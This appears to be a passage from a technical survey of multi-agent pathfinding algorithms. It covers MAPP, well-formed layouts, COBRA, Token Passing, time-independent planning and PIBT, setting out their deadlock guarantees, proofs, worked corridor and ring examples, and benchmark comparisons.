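On an open grid, a detour takes four moves around a straight stretch and two around a corner, so $\lambda$ is a small constant and the bound is $O(n^2m)$. If detours must go around large obstacles, $\lambda$ can grow in proportion to $m$, and the bound becomes $O(n^2m^2)$.

The running time has the same bounds, plus up to $O(m^2 \log m)$ for finding the detours, which can be the larger part when $\lambda$ is constant. Memory use is at most $O(nm)$ or $O(nm^2)$.

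These bounds are lower than the $O(nm^3)$ moves for Push and Rotate, but far above the number of moves made in practice. In De Wilde and his co-authors' comparison, with 2,000 agents on 14,098 vertices, $n^2m$ is about $5.6 \times 10^{10}$, but MAPP made about 498,000 moves. That was still far more than Push and Rotate made, even though Push and Rotate has the worse bound. The bounds guarantee that MAPP stops, but they are a poor guide to which planner finds shorter solutions.

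### Paths across other agents' goals

In a preliminary test on game maps, 70.57% of agents met all three conditions. Wang and Botea then dropped one condition at a time and counted how many agents met the other two. The share rose to 87.06% without alternate connectivity and 85.05% without target isolation, but only to 70.73% without the initial blank. They therefore relaxed alternate connectivity and target isolation and left the initial blank condition unchanged. The 2009 paper had sketched a way to relax that condition too, based on the front agents in a crowd leaving blanks for the agents behind them as they move off.

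The target isolation condition causes problems where goals lie close together, because a row of them acts as a wall. The relaxed condition lets agent $u$ plan a path or detour across the goal of agent $v$, provided $u$ reaches its own goal for good before $v$ does. Wang and Botea write this as $u \prec v$.

Suppose a third agent, C, joins the example above with vertex 3 as its goal. A and B both cross vertex 3, so $A \prec C$ and $B \prec C$. MAPP ranks A and B above C and does not count C as delivered until both have arrived. If C reaches vertex 3 early, A can push it aside as usual, and C returns to its goal during repositioning.

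This works as long as the relation has no cycles, since a cycle would require an agent to arrive before itself. Without cycles, the agents can follow a single order that respects every pair. The master's goal also stays free, because any undelivered agent whose path crossed it would have to rank above the master. Two agents that need to swap places still fail, because each starts on the other's goal and would have to arrive before the other.

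Whether there is a cycle can depend on which paths the agents choose. An instance belongs to the larger class, TI-SLIDABLE, if some choice of paths avoids cycles. Suppose $u$ can reach its goal by crossing either $v$'s goal or $w$'s, while $v$ can reach its goal only by crossing $u$'s. If $u$ crosses $v$'s goal, $u$ and $v$ must each arrive before the other, which is a cycle. If $u$ crosses $w$'s goal instead, the agents can arrive in the order $v, u, w$.

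Finding the right choice may require a systematic search through combinations of paths, which could take a lot of computation. MAPP takes a greedy approach. It heavily penalises crossing another agent's goal, so that agents do it only when they have no other way. If the resulting paths produce a cycle, MAPP takes agents off the certified list until no cycle remains. In the example it may drop $u$ or $v$, although a better choice of path would have kept both.

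The extended algorithm is therefore complete only for some class smaller than TI-SLIDABLE that still contains all of SLIDABLE. As in prioritised planning, the incompleteness comes from a path that the planner does not reconsider. But here the planner can identify, before any agent moves, which agents have lost their guarantee, and the agents still on the list are sure to arrive.

### Tunnels

A tunnel one vertex wide has no detours, so an agent that enters must push any agents already there out at the far end. This needs enough empty vertices, or blanks, beyond the tunnel. MAPP counts the blanks in what Wang and Botea call the buffer zone, which is the part of the agent's path between its last tunnel and its goal, together with the detours there. The agent may cross its tunnels if the buffer zone contains at least $L+2$ blanks, where $L$ is the length of the longest tunnel on its path.

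Kornhauser's test has a similar rule for corridors, but it counts blanks anywhere on the map, while MAPP counts only those in the buffer zone.

The agent also has to keep these blanks until it needs them. Lower-ranked agents may not move into its buffer zone, or push anyone else in, if that would leave fewer than $L+2$ blanks. Repositioning continues until there are at least $L+2$ again. The rest of the proof still holds, and the planner is complete for the class defined by this relaxed condition.

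An agent whose goal is inside a tunnel has no buffer zone, so MAPP cannot prove beforehand that the agent will reach its goal. In the corridor with the pocket, both goals are at dead ends, so neither relaxation helps A and B.

### Tests on game maps

Wang and Botea tested MAPP on ten of the largest maps from *Baldur's Gate*, with 13,765 to 51,586 vertices. On each map, they used ten instances for each number of agents from 100 to 2,000, in steps of 100, with random starts and goals. The 2,000 instances had 2.1 million agents in total. Each planner had ten minutes per instance.

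On four maps with long, narrow corridors and tunnels, the basic algorithm often certified fewer than half the agents when there were many. When paths could cross goals, it certified at least 93% on seven of the ten maps, whatever the number of agents. The other three maps had many one-vertex tunnels. With both relaxations, MAPP certified 98.82% of all agents. With 2,000 agents, it certified between 92% and 99.7%, depending on the map.

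| Planner | Agents delivered | Instances fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| MAPP, certified agents only | 98.82% | 34% |
| MAPP, all agents attempted | 99.86% | 84.5% |
| FAR | 81.87% | 70.6% |
| WHCA*, no diagonal moves | 80.87% | 58.3% |
| WHCA*, diagonal moves allowed | 77.84% | 71.25% |

The first row shows that although a high share of agents had certificates, about two thirds of the instances had at least one agent without one, so MAPP could not guarantee a complete solution for them. It still solved most of those instances when it tried to deliver every agent. The failures often left only one or two agents undelivered.

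FAR and WHCA* failed on a larger scale. With 2,000 agents, FAR delivered as few as 17.5%, and WHCA* as few as 16.7% without diagonal moves and 12.3% with them. Both often ran out of time with far fewer agents. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to WHCA*, because the tested version had no priority system for replanning, whereas Silver's original changes the agents' priorities over time. The tested version used a window of eight steps, which did better on these maps than twenty.

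The maps were also fairly empty. Even 2,000 agents on the smallest map fill less than 15% of its vertices, and random goals seldom require agents to swap places, a case MAPP can never certify. The share of certified agents could be much lower in a crowded warehouse where robots queue in narrow aisles.

Wang and Botea compared speed only on instances that every planner solved, which leaves out the hardest ones. MAPP took about ten times as long as FAR on average and about as long as WHCA*. It spent most of that time finding detours. A user can compute these once per map and reuse them, except those that pass through a new goal. With the detours already computed, MAPP took 2.18 times as long as FAR and was about five times faster than WHCA*.

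On the same instances, the agents' total travel distance under MAPP was on average 20% longer than under FAR, 7% longer than under WHCA* without diagonal moves and 31% longer than under WHCA* with them. The results ranged from 4.8% shorter than FAR to 153% longer. The planned paths were only 1.4% longer than the shortest possible, so nearly all the extra distance came from pushing agents aside and undoing moves. The increase was greatest on maps with many corners, where the agents all follow the same edges and repeatedly block each other.

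These figures include an improvement to repositioning. Undoing moves in strict reverse order can send an agent back along most of its path because an agent at the other end of the map has an older move to undo. The improved version counts the visits still to be undone at each vertex. An agent stops once it is on its path, the vertex ahead is empty, and the counts show that no other agent will come back through either vertex. It may not stop on a vertex that was directly ahead of another agent when the progression step began. The improvement cut the distance spent on undoing by 59.7% and the total distance by 30.4%.

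Later versions did slightly better. Wang's doctoral thesis, *Scalable cooperative multi-agent pathfinding with tractability and completeness guarantees*, reports that 99.98% of agents were delivered, with an average travel distance 76% longer than if agents could pass through one another. Wang's earlier abstract, *Massively Multi-Agent Pathfinding made Tractable, Efficient, and with Completeness Guarantees* (2011), puts the excess over a lower bound at only 19%.

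### What has superseded MAPP

The 2009 paper presented SLIDABLE as probably the first formally defined class of instances that a planner can solve in polynomial time, although Kornhauser had covered every instance on undirected graphs 25 years earlier. MAPP's contribution was speed on large maps, an advantage that did not last long.

Unlike MAPP, Push and Rotate (2013) needs no detours and can deliver agents that want to exchange places. On the smallest of the ten *Baldur's Gate* maps, its solutions were within a few percent of the sum of the shortest paths. MAPP needed so many more moves that *Push and Rotate* left it out of the remaining experiments. In 2014, Wilt and Botea found that as a map fills up, agents under MAPP get stuck in jams at doorways. Higher-ranked agents eventually get through by sliding the others around, but this takes so long that the makespan rises steeply. On maps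 where one large room takes up most of the space, MAPP still matched or beat Wilt and Botea's planner.

More recent planners also handle much denser crowds. LaCAM, from 2022, solved every benchmark instance with 400 agents on a 32 × 32 grid with obstacles on a fifth of the cells, according to *LaCAM*, so the agents filled about half of the free cells. It searches through configurations and generates each next one with PIBT, a fast rule-based planner, as *Anytime Multi-Agent Path Finding using Operation Parallelism in Large Neighborhood Search* (2024) explains. Each time the search returns to a configuration, it adds a constraint on where some agent has to be next, as *Improving LaCAM for Scalable Eventually Optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2023) describes. The search is complete but can take exponential time in the worst case, whereas MAPP never does.

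For a whole instance on an undirected graph, a solvability test followed by Push and Rotate now gives a broader guarantee than MAPP's certificate. The list of certified agents is still useful when the whole instance has no solution, because it shows which agents can reach their goals if the others do not block them.

### Decoupled but not distributed

MAPP finds each path with a separate search, but everything else relies on information about all the agents. Checking target isolation requires knowing every agent's goal, and the ranking is a single order that covers the whole map. Repositioning uses a record of all the agents' moves, and even the version with counters counts every agent's visits.

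Robots that see only their surroundings could follow some of MAPP's rules. Given their paths and ranks, each could respect the private zones near it and shift its neighbours along a short detour. But a progression step ends only when no agent anywhere on the map can move. A robot that sees only a few vertices around itself cannot tell when the step has ended, so it would not know when to start undoing its moves.

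## Can the layout or the choice of routes rule out deadlock?

MAPP has to check each new set of starts and goals, because its certificates depend on them. In many workplaces, though, robots stop only at certain spots, such as workstations or charging bays. The site's designer can place those spots so that a simple planner never gets stuck. If the layout is fixed, a planner may still be able to choose routes on which no deadlock can form.

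### Well-formed layouts

An endpoint is a place where an agent may stop for a long time. A layout is well-formed if every pair of endpoints is connected by a path that avoids all other endpoints. Čáp, Vokřínek and Kleiner (2017), in *Complete Decentralized Method for On-Line Multi-Robot Trajectory Planning in Valid Infrastructures*, compare such a layout to a road network, where a car can get from any parking place to any other without crossing a third. For robots of radius $r$ that move freely over a floor, the path must also keep the robot's centre at least $r$ from the walls and $2r$ from every other endpoint.

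In the corridor with the pocket, the three dead ends 1, 5 and P form a well-formed layout. Adding any other vertex would make it ill-formed. For example, a robot parked at 2 would cut vertex 1 off from the rest.

*Well-Connected Set and Its Application to Multi-Robot Path Planning* (Guo and Yu, 2024) calls an instance well-formed if every agent has a path to its goal that avoids every other agent's start and goal. The layout is fine, but A and B's instance is not well-formed because A's goal is B's start. Two agents that must swap places always fail this test and MAPP's, however much room they have.

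Prioritised planning fails when an earlier agent runs into a later one or parks in its way, and well-formedness helps with both problems. If no earlier agent crosses a later agent's start, the later agent can wait there until all the others have parked, then take the path that avoids their goals.

### Keeping the starts clear

An ordinary prioritised planner may still send an earlier agent over a later one's start. The revised version by Čáp and colleagues makes each agent treat the starts of all later agents as walls. Number the agents in planning order and write $s_i$ and $g_i$ for the start and goal of agent $i$. The revised planner is sure to succeed if every agent $i$ has a path to its goal that avoids

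- $s_j$ for every later agent $j > i$, and
- $g_j$ for every earlier agent $j < i$.

The proof is by induction on the agents. Agent 1 has a path that avoids the starts of all later agents, so it gets a trajectory. Suppose agents 1 to $i-1$ have trajectories. They have all stopped at their goals by some time $\bar t$, and none of them crosses $s_i$. Agent $i$ can therefore wait at $s_i$ until $\bar t$ and then follow its own path, which avoids the goals of those earlier agents. Because this trajectory exists, a complete single-agent search will find it or a quicker one.

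The condition can hold for one planning order and fail for another. Suppose A stands at vertex 2 of the corridor and wants to reach 4, while B stands behind it at 1 and wants to reach 3. The instance is not well-formed, because B has to cross A's start. If A plans first, the condition still holds. If B plans first, it must treat vertex 2 as an obstacle and cannot leave vertex 1, so the revised planner reports failure. Ordinary prioritised planning solves this instance in either order, because the two agents can move along the corridor together.

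Čáp and colleagues compared the two versions in simulation on maps of an empty hall, an office corridor and a warehouse, with up to 50, 30 and 60 robots respectively and 25 random instances for each number of robots. When the robots travelled between the endpoints of a well-formed layout, the revised planner solved every instance, while ordinary prioritised planning and the reactive method ORCA each failed on some. When starts and goals could be anywhere, the revised planner solved fewer instances than the ordinary one. A start in a narrow passage closes that passage to every agent planned earlier for the whole plan, even though the agent standing there might have moved away in time.

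These results show that prioritised planning solves every well-formed instance in any order only if earlier agents also keep off later agents' starts, a condition missing from the claim that Guo and Yu repeat from earlier work. *Spatiotemporal and Multi-Robot Motion Planning on Graphs of Space-Time Convex Sets* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for continuous space and time, and adds this condition explicitly by reserving every other robot's start and goal.

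### Letting the robots plan for themselves

Čáp and colleagues also give a decentralised version in which each robot computes its own trajectory and broadcasts it to all the others. Every robot stores the latest trajectories of the robots that rank above it. When a new one arrives, the robot checks its own trajectory against the stored ones. If there is a conflict, it replans and broadcasts the new trajectory. Otherwise it sends nothing.

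The ranking prevents robots from triggering one another's replanning forever. The top robot ignores all the others, so it broadcasts once. After that, the second robot's store never changes, so it plans at most once more and then stops broadcasting. The same argument applies to each lower robot in turn. Once all have stopped, each robot has checked its trajectory against the final trajectories of the robots above it, so there are no collisions. If the condition on paths also holds, replanning never fails, because every trajectory a robot receives avoids its start.

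The robots work asynchronously, whereas an older decentralised version made them all wait at the end of each round for the slowest one. In the simulations, the asynchronous version reached a solution sooner but sent more messages, since two conflicts that arrive separately can cause two replannings instead of one.

The proof assumes that every message eventually arrives, and in the order sent. When Čáp and colleagues adapted the method for drones, the radio link did not guarantee delivery, so they made the drones resend their trajectories at regular intervals. They also went back to ordinary prioritised planning, partly because a drone can receive a new task anywhere in the air, where the condition on paths may not hold. The drone system therefore has no completeness guarantee.

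### COBRA: planning against a token

So far all the tasks are known at the outset. In a factory, a worker may call a robot at any moment, and it would be wasteful to stop the whole fleet and plan everything again. COBRA (Continuous Best-Response Approach), the method of Čáp, Vokřínek and Kleiner, plans only the new trip. The robots share a token, a block of data that holds everyone's current trajectory and that only one robot can hold at a time. When a robot gets a new task, it does the following:

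1. It requests the token and deletes its own old trajectory from it.
2. It searches for the fastest trajectory that starts from its present endpoint after a short planning window, reaches the goal, stays there for good, and avoids every other trajectory in the token.
3. It writes this trajectory into the token, releases the token and sets off.

The layout must be well-formed, and the robots must start at different endpoints. Every goal must be an endpoint that is not another robot's destination, and a robot accepts a new task only after finishing the previous one.

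The proof that every task succeeds uses induction to show that whenever a robot takes the token, the trajectories in it are free of collisions and each ends with its robot staying permanently at an endpoint. This is true at the start, when each robot has registered a trajectory that keeps it at its own endpoint.

Suppose the claim is true when a robot at endpoint $s$ takes the token to plan a trip to $g$. The robot's old trajectory stays at $s$ forever, so no other trajectory in the token crosses $s$ from now on. The robot can therefore wait there until all the others have stopped. They then stand on endpoints other than $s$ and $g$, and because the layout is well-formed, there is a path from $s$ to $g$ that avoids them. So a suitable trajectory exists, and a complete search finds one. The new trajectory avoids all the others and ends at an endpoint, so the claim is still true for the next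 robot.

COBRA needs no separate rule about starts. A parked robot's trajectory is already in the token, so the others plan around it.

The same reasoning bounds the delay. If $r$ is the longest time any robot needs to travel between two endpoints when alone, each of the $n$ robots adds at most $r$ to the wait, so a robot arrives within $nr$ of receiving its task, not counting the planning window. The computing time per task grows with $n^2$.

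Čáp and colleagues compared COBRA with ORCA in simulations of a hall, a warehouse and an office. Each robot made four trips to random free endpoints, and a run failed if any robot had not finished within ten minutes, although the average trip took less than 33 seconds. Every COBRA run succeeded, but some ORCA runs ended in deadlock, most often in the narrow passages of the office. COBRA's trips were also up to 48% faster in the harder settings. ORCA did better where conflicts were simple, because its robots set off at once and can pass close to each other, whereas COBRA's robots first wait out a three-second planning window and move on a grid.

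COBRA can also solve the corridor if it is given the right tasks. B first goes from 5 to P, then A goes from 1 to 5, and finally B goes from P to 1. Each trip is legal, and if planning takes no time, the result is the six-step solution in which B steps aside. But COBRA only plans the trips it receives, so something else has to decide to send B to the pocket. Guo and Yu describe how a planner can do this by finding rings of agents that each need another's place and sending one agent from the ring to a spare endpoint. There must be more endpoints than agents, and the corridor has three endpoints and two agents.

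COBRA avoids the limits of local observation because the robot holding the token has as much information as a central planner. Lee and colleagues object that token passing assumes unrestricted communication among all the agents, which a real site may not have. Robots also plan one at a time, so a robot that lost its connection while holding the token would delay every new trip until the system recovered.

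### Pickup and delivery

COBRA requires that no other robot occupies the destination. In a warehouse, that rule can cause a deadlock, because an idle robot may be resting at the shelf where the next task begins. Ma, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding for Online Pickup and Delivery Tasks*, deal with this by adding parking places to the definition of a well-formed problem. Under their definition, a problem is well-formed if it has finitely many tasks, a path between any two endpoints that avoids all other endpoints, and at least as many endpoints without tasks as agents.

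Their algorithm, Token Passing (TP), lets each free agent that gets the token choose the task with the nearest pickup point, excluding tasks whose pickup or delivery point is the end of another agent's path. If no task remains, the agent stays where it is, unless it is on the delivery point of a waiting task, in which case it moves to another endpoint. One is always available, because the other $m-1$ agents can block at most $m-1$ of the $m$ or more parking places. So no agent blocks a delivery point forever, and every task eventually gets an agent. The rest of the proof is the same as COBRA's.

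In a variant called TPTS (Token Passing with Task Swaps), an agent can take over a task from another agent that is still on its way to the pickup point. Ma and colleagues tested both against a central planner based on CBS, in a simulated warehouse of 21 × 35 cells with 500 tasks. With 50 agents and one new task per step, the results were:

| Planner | Average steps to finish a task | Computing time per step |
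|---|---|---|
| TP | 49.1 | 4 ms |
| TPTS | 30.3 | 128 ms |
| Central planner | 26.6 | 2.2 s |

TP therefore plans faster than the central planner, but tasks wait longer. The gap in waiting time was smaller when tasks came in faster than the agents could handle them. At ten new tasks per step, the central planner finished them only 20% quicker than TP. The guarantee also extends to more realistic motion. *Lifelong Path Planning with Kinematic Constraints for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery* (2018) presents a form of TP that respects kinematic constraints, keeps a safety distance between agents and still solves every well-formed problem.

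### What a well-formed site gives up

In a well-formed grid with four neighbours per cell, every endpoint needs a neighbouring cell that is not an endpoint. Each such cell can serve at most three endpoints because it also needs a way out, so endpoints can take up at most three quarters of a large grid. Guo and Yu's programs filled about 63% of the cells in square grids with endpoints, and roughly 50% to 60% on maps from games and cities. Finding the largest set of endpoints is NP-hard, so on large maps they used a greedy method, which took about half an hour for a map of 43,151 cells.

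This is acceptable for a new site, but existing buildings and open-ended tasks are harder. For a given set of tasks and one planning order, Čáp and colleagues' condition takes only $n$ ordinary path searches to check, and they suggest rejecting or delaying a new task that would break it. Tasks that fail the check in one order may still pass in another. If tasks can arise anywhere, no advance check can cover them all. Yamauchi, Miyashita and Sugawara (2022), in *Standby-Based Deadlock Avoidance Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Tasks*, point out that many pickup-and-delivery methods assume a purpose-built grid, whereas a construction site is more like a maze, with few places to stop.

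Dense warehouses also put workstations in dead ends and narrow aisles, where a stationary robot blocks others. One remedy is to let robots visit such places but rest only elsewhere. In *Dynamic Haven Selection for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery in Constrained Warehouses*, Hirayama, Yoshida and colleagues (2026) set aside protected waiting places called Havens. Before a robot accepts a task, it must have a complete collision-free path to the pickup point, then the delivery point, then back to a Haven. The rest of the floor only has to be connected, contain all the task locations and adjoin every Haven. In the corridor, vertices 1 and 5 could be Havens, and a robot could then deliver to the junction, vertex 3, which cannot be an endpoint in a well-formed layout.

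Hirayama and colleagues' planner, A♯, lets a robot retreat to a different Haven after each task. The old Haven stays reserved until the robot has left it, since another robot might otherwise plan a path through it while it is still occupied. They prove that A♯ delivers every task in any finite series. In 14,400 simulated cases on four maps, both A♯ and a version with fixed Havens finished every task. A♯ had a significantly shorter makespan in 107 of the 138 settings with spare Havens, and was never significantly worse.

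### Paths that work at any speed

COBRA's proof assumes that robots follow their trajectories perfectly. Real robots run late, and two that should have passed a junction one after the other may meet there instead. *Offline Time-Independent Multi-Agent Path Planning* (Okumura, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021) removes timing from the plan. Each agent gets a fixed path in advance, and on each turn it moves to the next vertex if that vertex is empty. The paths are a solution, called OTIMAPP, only if every agent arrives under any order of turns in which no agent stops taking turns for good.

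Such paths have to exclude two kinds of deadlock. In a cyclic deadlock, the agents form a ring in which each one needs the vertex occupied by the next. In a terminal deadlock, one agent has parked at its goal and another still has to pass through that vertex. A deadlock matters only if it is reachable, meaning that some order of turns leads to it.

Okumura and colleagues prove that a set of paths is a solution exactly when no deadlock of either kind is reachable. If a deadlock is reachable, some order of turns will produce it. The proof of the converse uses the total number of steps the agents still have to take, which never rises. If this number is above zero and nobody can move, each unfinished agent is blocked by another agent. The blocking agent cannot have finished, since this would be a terminal deadlock, so it is stuck as well. Following the chain of blocked agents eventually leads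 back to one already visited, which gives a cyclic deadlock. If no deadlocks are reachable, the number therefore keeps falling until it reaches zero.

The ring of eight vertices on which LRA* livelocked has a solution of this kind. A goes from 2 through 3 to 4, and B goes from 3 the long way round, through 4, 5, 6 and 7, to 0. B's path crosses A's goal, but A cannot reach 4 until B has left it, so the deadlock cannot occur.

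The corridor with the pocket has no such solution. If A takes all the turns first, it ends up at 4 whatever its path, waiting for 5. B still stands at 5 and can only leave through 4.

Finding a solution is NP-hard and verifying one is co-NP-complete, so a fast method for either is unlikely. Okumura and colleagues' planners therefore use a stricter test, which requires that no path crosses another agent's goal and that the paths contain no cyclic deadlock, even an unreachable one. This test rejects the solution on the ring. One planner is a form of prioritised planning. The other, deadlock-based search, works like CBS but bans an agent from using an edge in one direction, rather than from being in a place at a certain time. There are only finitely many such bans, so the search reports failure if no set of paths passes the test, whereas CBS can run forever.

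Within five minutes, the planners could handle tens of agents on standard grids. Okumura and colleagues then simulated random delays on a 32 × 32 grid with 35 agents. When each agent's chance of failing to move was up to 80%, their planner's total travelling time was 1,730 steps, compared with 1,841 for an online planner that decides one step at a time and 2,551 for robots that keep to the visiting order of a central plan. The comparison includes only instances their planner had solved. The other two methods plan much faster and can handle 200 agents.

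### One-way lanes and full rings

FAR's one-way streets prevent most head-on meetings, but rings of waiting agents can still form. *Bin Assignment and Decentralized Path Planning for Multi-Robot Parcel Sorting* (Guo, Feng and Yu, 2023) uses similar streets and lets full rings rotate. The floor is divided into blocks of 3 × 3 cells, each with a bin in the middle, and the one-way rule lengthens any trip by at most five steps.

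Each robot sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it and can send messages to the robots there. It sends a message to the robot ahead, which passes it on. If the message comes back, the robot is part of a ring, and the whole ring moves forward one step with priority over all other robots. Otherwise, two robots about to enter the same cell compare priorities. A robot that still has a parcel to deliver goes first. If that doesn't settle it, the robot with farther to go goes first, and any remaining tie is broken at random.

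Guo, Feng and Yu call the planner "probabilistically deadlock-free". Robots never park, because each one gets a new task on arrival, so the only danger is that a robot waits forever to cross a ring of robots that never stops moving. For this to happen, the robots on the ring would have to shuttle endlessly between one pickup station and one bin. The parcels at a station have a random mix of destinations, so this should eventually end. The argument takes only a few lines and gives no limit on the wait. It would also fail at a station that received only one type of parcel.

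In simulations, central planners based on CBS moved more parcels than the decentralised planner on a small map. But on a map of 47 × 92 cells with 300 robots, they took more than half a second of computing time per robot, while the decentralised planner was orders of magnitude faster with comparable throughput.

One-way lanes can also make other planners safe from deadlock. *OpenRing* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) considers lanes divided into segments that each hold at least two vehicles. A deadlock forms when every segment of a ring is full and the vehicle at the head of each one needs to enter the next. OpenRing lets any planner propose routes and an order of passage, but refuses a move that would take the last free place on such a ring. With two places per segment, it can check this by following a single chain of full segments. A coordinator keeps count of the vehicles in each segment,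 so the check does not rely only on what the robots can see.

The planner's order also expires after a while, because vehicles that keep following an outdated order can block one another even when every segment has room. Lin and colleagues ran PBS, PIBT and LaCAM on eight floor layouts. When the vehicles had to follow the planner's order, 80 of the 126 runs ended in deadlock, compared with none under OpenRing.

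This safety limits throughput. If vehicles may stop at any time and must never be left standing in a crossing, a segment with $B$ places can hold at most $B$ vehicles. Each vehicle takes at least the traversal time $T_s$ to get through, so no rule can move more than $B/T_s$ vehicles through the segment per unit of time.

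## Can agents that choose one step at a time all be sure to arrive?

Well-formed layouts and one-way lanes prevent deadlock by limiting where agents may stop or drive. PIBT (Priority Inheritance with Backtracking) sets no such limits. Agents plan only their next step, as in WHCA* with a window of one, and an agent with high priority can make others move out of its way. On maps with enough loops, this guarantees reachability, meaning that every agent visits its goal, though not necessarily at the same time.

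### How the agents choose

At each step, the agents choose their next vertices in order of priority. An agent's priority rises by one with every step it spends away from its goal and drops to the bottom when it arrives. A fixed fraction, different for each agent, breaks ties.

When its turn comes, an agent considers its own vertex and the neighbouring ones, starting with the one nearest its goal. It skips any vertex that another agent has reserved for this step, and it may not swap places with an agent that is pushing it. It reserves the first vertex that remains. If a second agent stands there and has not yet chosen, it inherits the first agent's higher priority and must choose immediately. Without this rule, an agent with a priority between theirs could choose first and take the second agent's only way out.

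If the pushed agent finds a vertex, it reports success and both can move. If it finds none, it stays where it is and reports failure, and the agent that pushed it backtracks by trying its next choice.

For example, take a map of two triangles, 1-2-3 and 3-4-5, that share vertex 3. Agents A, B, C and D, in order of priority, stand at 1, 3, 4 and 5, and their goals are 5, 4, 1 and 2. In the first step:

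1. A reserves vertex 3, where B stands. B inherits A's priority.
2. B reserves its goal, vertex 4, and pushes C.
3. A has reserved 3 and B has reserved 4, so C can only try 5. It pushes D.
4. D has nowhere to go, because the others have reserved 3, 4 and 5. It reports failure to C, which has no other choice and reports failure to B. C and D stay put.
5. B cannot stay at 3, enter 5 or swap with A. It takes the empty vertex 2 and reports success, so A moves to 3.

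The agents then continue by the same rules, waiting whenever that is as good as moving:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 3 | **5** | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | **4** | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Agent C | 4 | 4 | 3 | **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent D | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | **2** | 2 |

Bold type marks each agent's first arrival. In step 2, A pushes D, D pushes C, and C takes the vertex A is leaving, so the full triangle rotates. Later, D and B push A off its goal and then back onto it.

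### What the agents have to tell one another

Two agents can affect each other directly only if they are at most two moves apart, since they might then choose the same vertex. Chains of such neighbours form groups, and different groups can plan independently at the same time. Each agent needs the map, its own position and goal, contact with agents up to two vertices away, and the priorities of the agents around it. Agents can store these priorities and announce only resets.

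Okumura et al. show that the number of messages in a step grows only in proportion to the number of agents, because each agent chooses at most once and reports back at most once. The messages can still travel a long way. In the example, D's failure reaches B through C, and all four agents belong to one group. In a crowded warehouse, a group could include nearly every robot. PIBT uses this relaying to make up for the agents' short sight, so an agent can learn of an empty vertex at the far end of a queue without seeing it.

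The agents also have to work out who belongs to each group before they start choosing, and then all move at the same moment. When Okumura et al. demonstrated PIBT with small robots on a 7 × 5 grid, they ran it centrally, using a laptop to track all the robots and send each one its next move.

PIBT, run centrally on an ordinary laptop, planned a step for 10,000 agents in about ten milliseconds on a map of 96,603 cells, using distances computed beforehand.

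### Why every agent arrives

The guarantee requires that every two adjacent vertices lie on a simple ring (one that visits no vertex twice) of at least three vertices. The main step of the proof shows that, under this condition, the agent with the highest priority can always move towards its goal.

Suppose A has top priority and stands at $u$, and $v$ is the next vertex on a shortest path to A's goal. A chooses first, so nobody has reserved $v$. If $v$ is empty, A moves there. If B stands there, suppose for contradiction that B reports failure.

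1. Success passes straight back along a chain of pushes. So if B fails, every agent that B pushed, directly or through others, has failed too.
2. Follow the ring from $v$, away from $u$. The next vertex cannot be empty, or an agent would have moved there and succeeded. It therefore holds an agent, which must also have failed. The same reasoning applies to every further vertex until the ring returns to $u$.
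3. The last agent on the ring stands next to $u$. A is leaving $u$, and no one else has reserved it, since any agent that did would have succeeded. The last agent is not B, because the ring has at least three vertices, so a move to $u$ would not be a swap with A. It could have moved there, which contradicts its failure.

The top agent therefore gets one step closer to its goal each time. No agent that is still travelling can overtake it, because all their priorities rise at the same rate. It arrives within $\mathrm{diam}(G)$ steps, where the diameter $\mathrm{diam}(G)$ is the greatest distance between any two vertices. Its priority then drops, and another agent takes the lead. With $n$ agents, each one visits its goal within

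$$\mathrm{diam}(G) \times n$$

steps. For the two triangles this is 2 × 4 = 8, and the last agent arrives at step 6. If agents receive new goals as they go, an agent with a new goal has at most $n-1$ others ahead of it, so the same bound applies to each trip.

PIBT therefore needs no parking places in a warehouse. Okumura et al. compared it with Token Passing on the usual 21 × 35-cell map, letting each idle robot head for the nearest waiting task. With 50 robots, 500 tasks and one new task per step, tasks took an average of 25 steps from issue to completion under PIBT and 44 under Token Passing. Total computing time was 0.3 seconds for PIBT and 14 seconds for Token Passing. A robot using Token Passing has to plan around idle robots, which PIBT lets it push aside.

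### Which maps qualify

*winPIBT* (Okumura, Tamura and Défago, 2019) calls a map "dodgeable" if every two adjacent vertices lie on such a ring. Other papers state the condition in importantly different ways.

*Deadlock-Free Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Problem Using Priority Inheritance* (Fujitani, Yamauchi et al., 2022) describes PIBT as limited to biconnected maps, which stay connected after the loss of any one vertex. Biconnectivity is sufficient for PIBT's guarantee but stricter than necessary. The two triangles joined at vertex 3 are not biconnected, since removing that vertex separates them, but the guarantee still holds because every edge lies on a ring.

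*Loosely Synchronized Rule-Based Planning for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Asynchronous Actions* (Zhou, Zhao and Ren, 2024) requires only that every vertex lies on a ring, which is too weak to guarantee that every agent arrives. Suppose an edge between 3 and 4 joins the triangles 1-2-3 and 4-5-6. Agents fill 4-5-6, and agent A, which has top priority, is at 3 and needs to reach 5. The agents in 4-5-6 cannot make room because A blocks their only exit. A stays at 3, the closest it can get, and its priority keeps rising. It waits there forever, even if there are empty vertices behind it.

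The original proof also assumes that a full ring may rotate. For the case where rotation is forbidden, Okumura et al. prove the same bound for a modified PIBT on biconnected maps with at least one empty vertex. The two triangles that share vertex 3 would no longer qualify. After step 1 in the example, A is at 3 and the only empty vertex is 1, behind it. C and D could make room for A only by rotating with it, so A would be stuck.

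### Why this is not completeness

Agents can keep pushing one another off their goals. The ring of five vertices on which Push and Swap failed shows how. A starts at 1 with goal 2, and B starts at 2 with goal 1. A has priority at first:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Agent B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A arrives at step 1 and B at step 3, within the bound of 2 × 2 = 4 steps. At step 4, the agents are back where they started, again with A ahead, and they repeat the cycle forever. The long way round would solve the instance, but B never takes it because the shorter way from vertex 3 to its goal leads through A.

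In the corridor with the pocket, no edge lies on a ring, and PIBT loses reachability as well. If A has priority, the agents move as follows:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Agent B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

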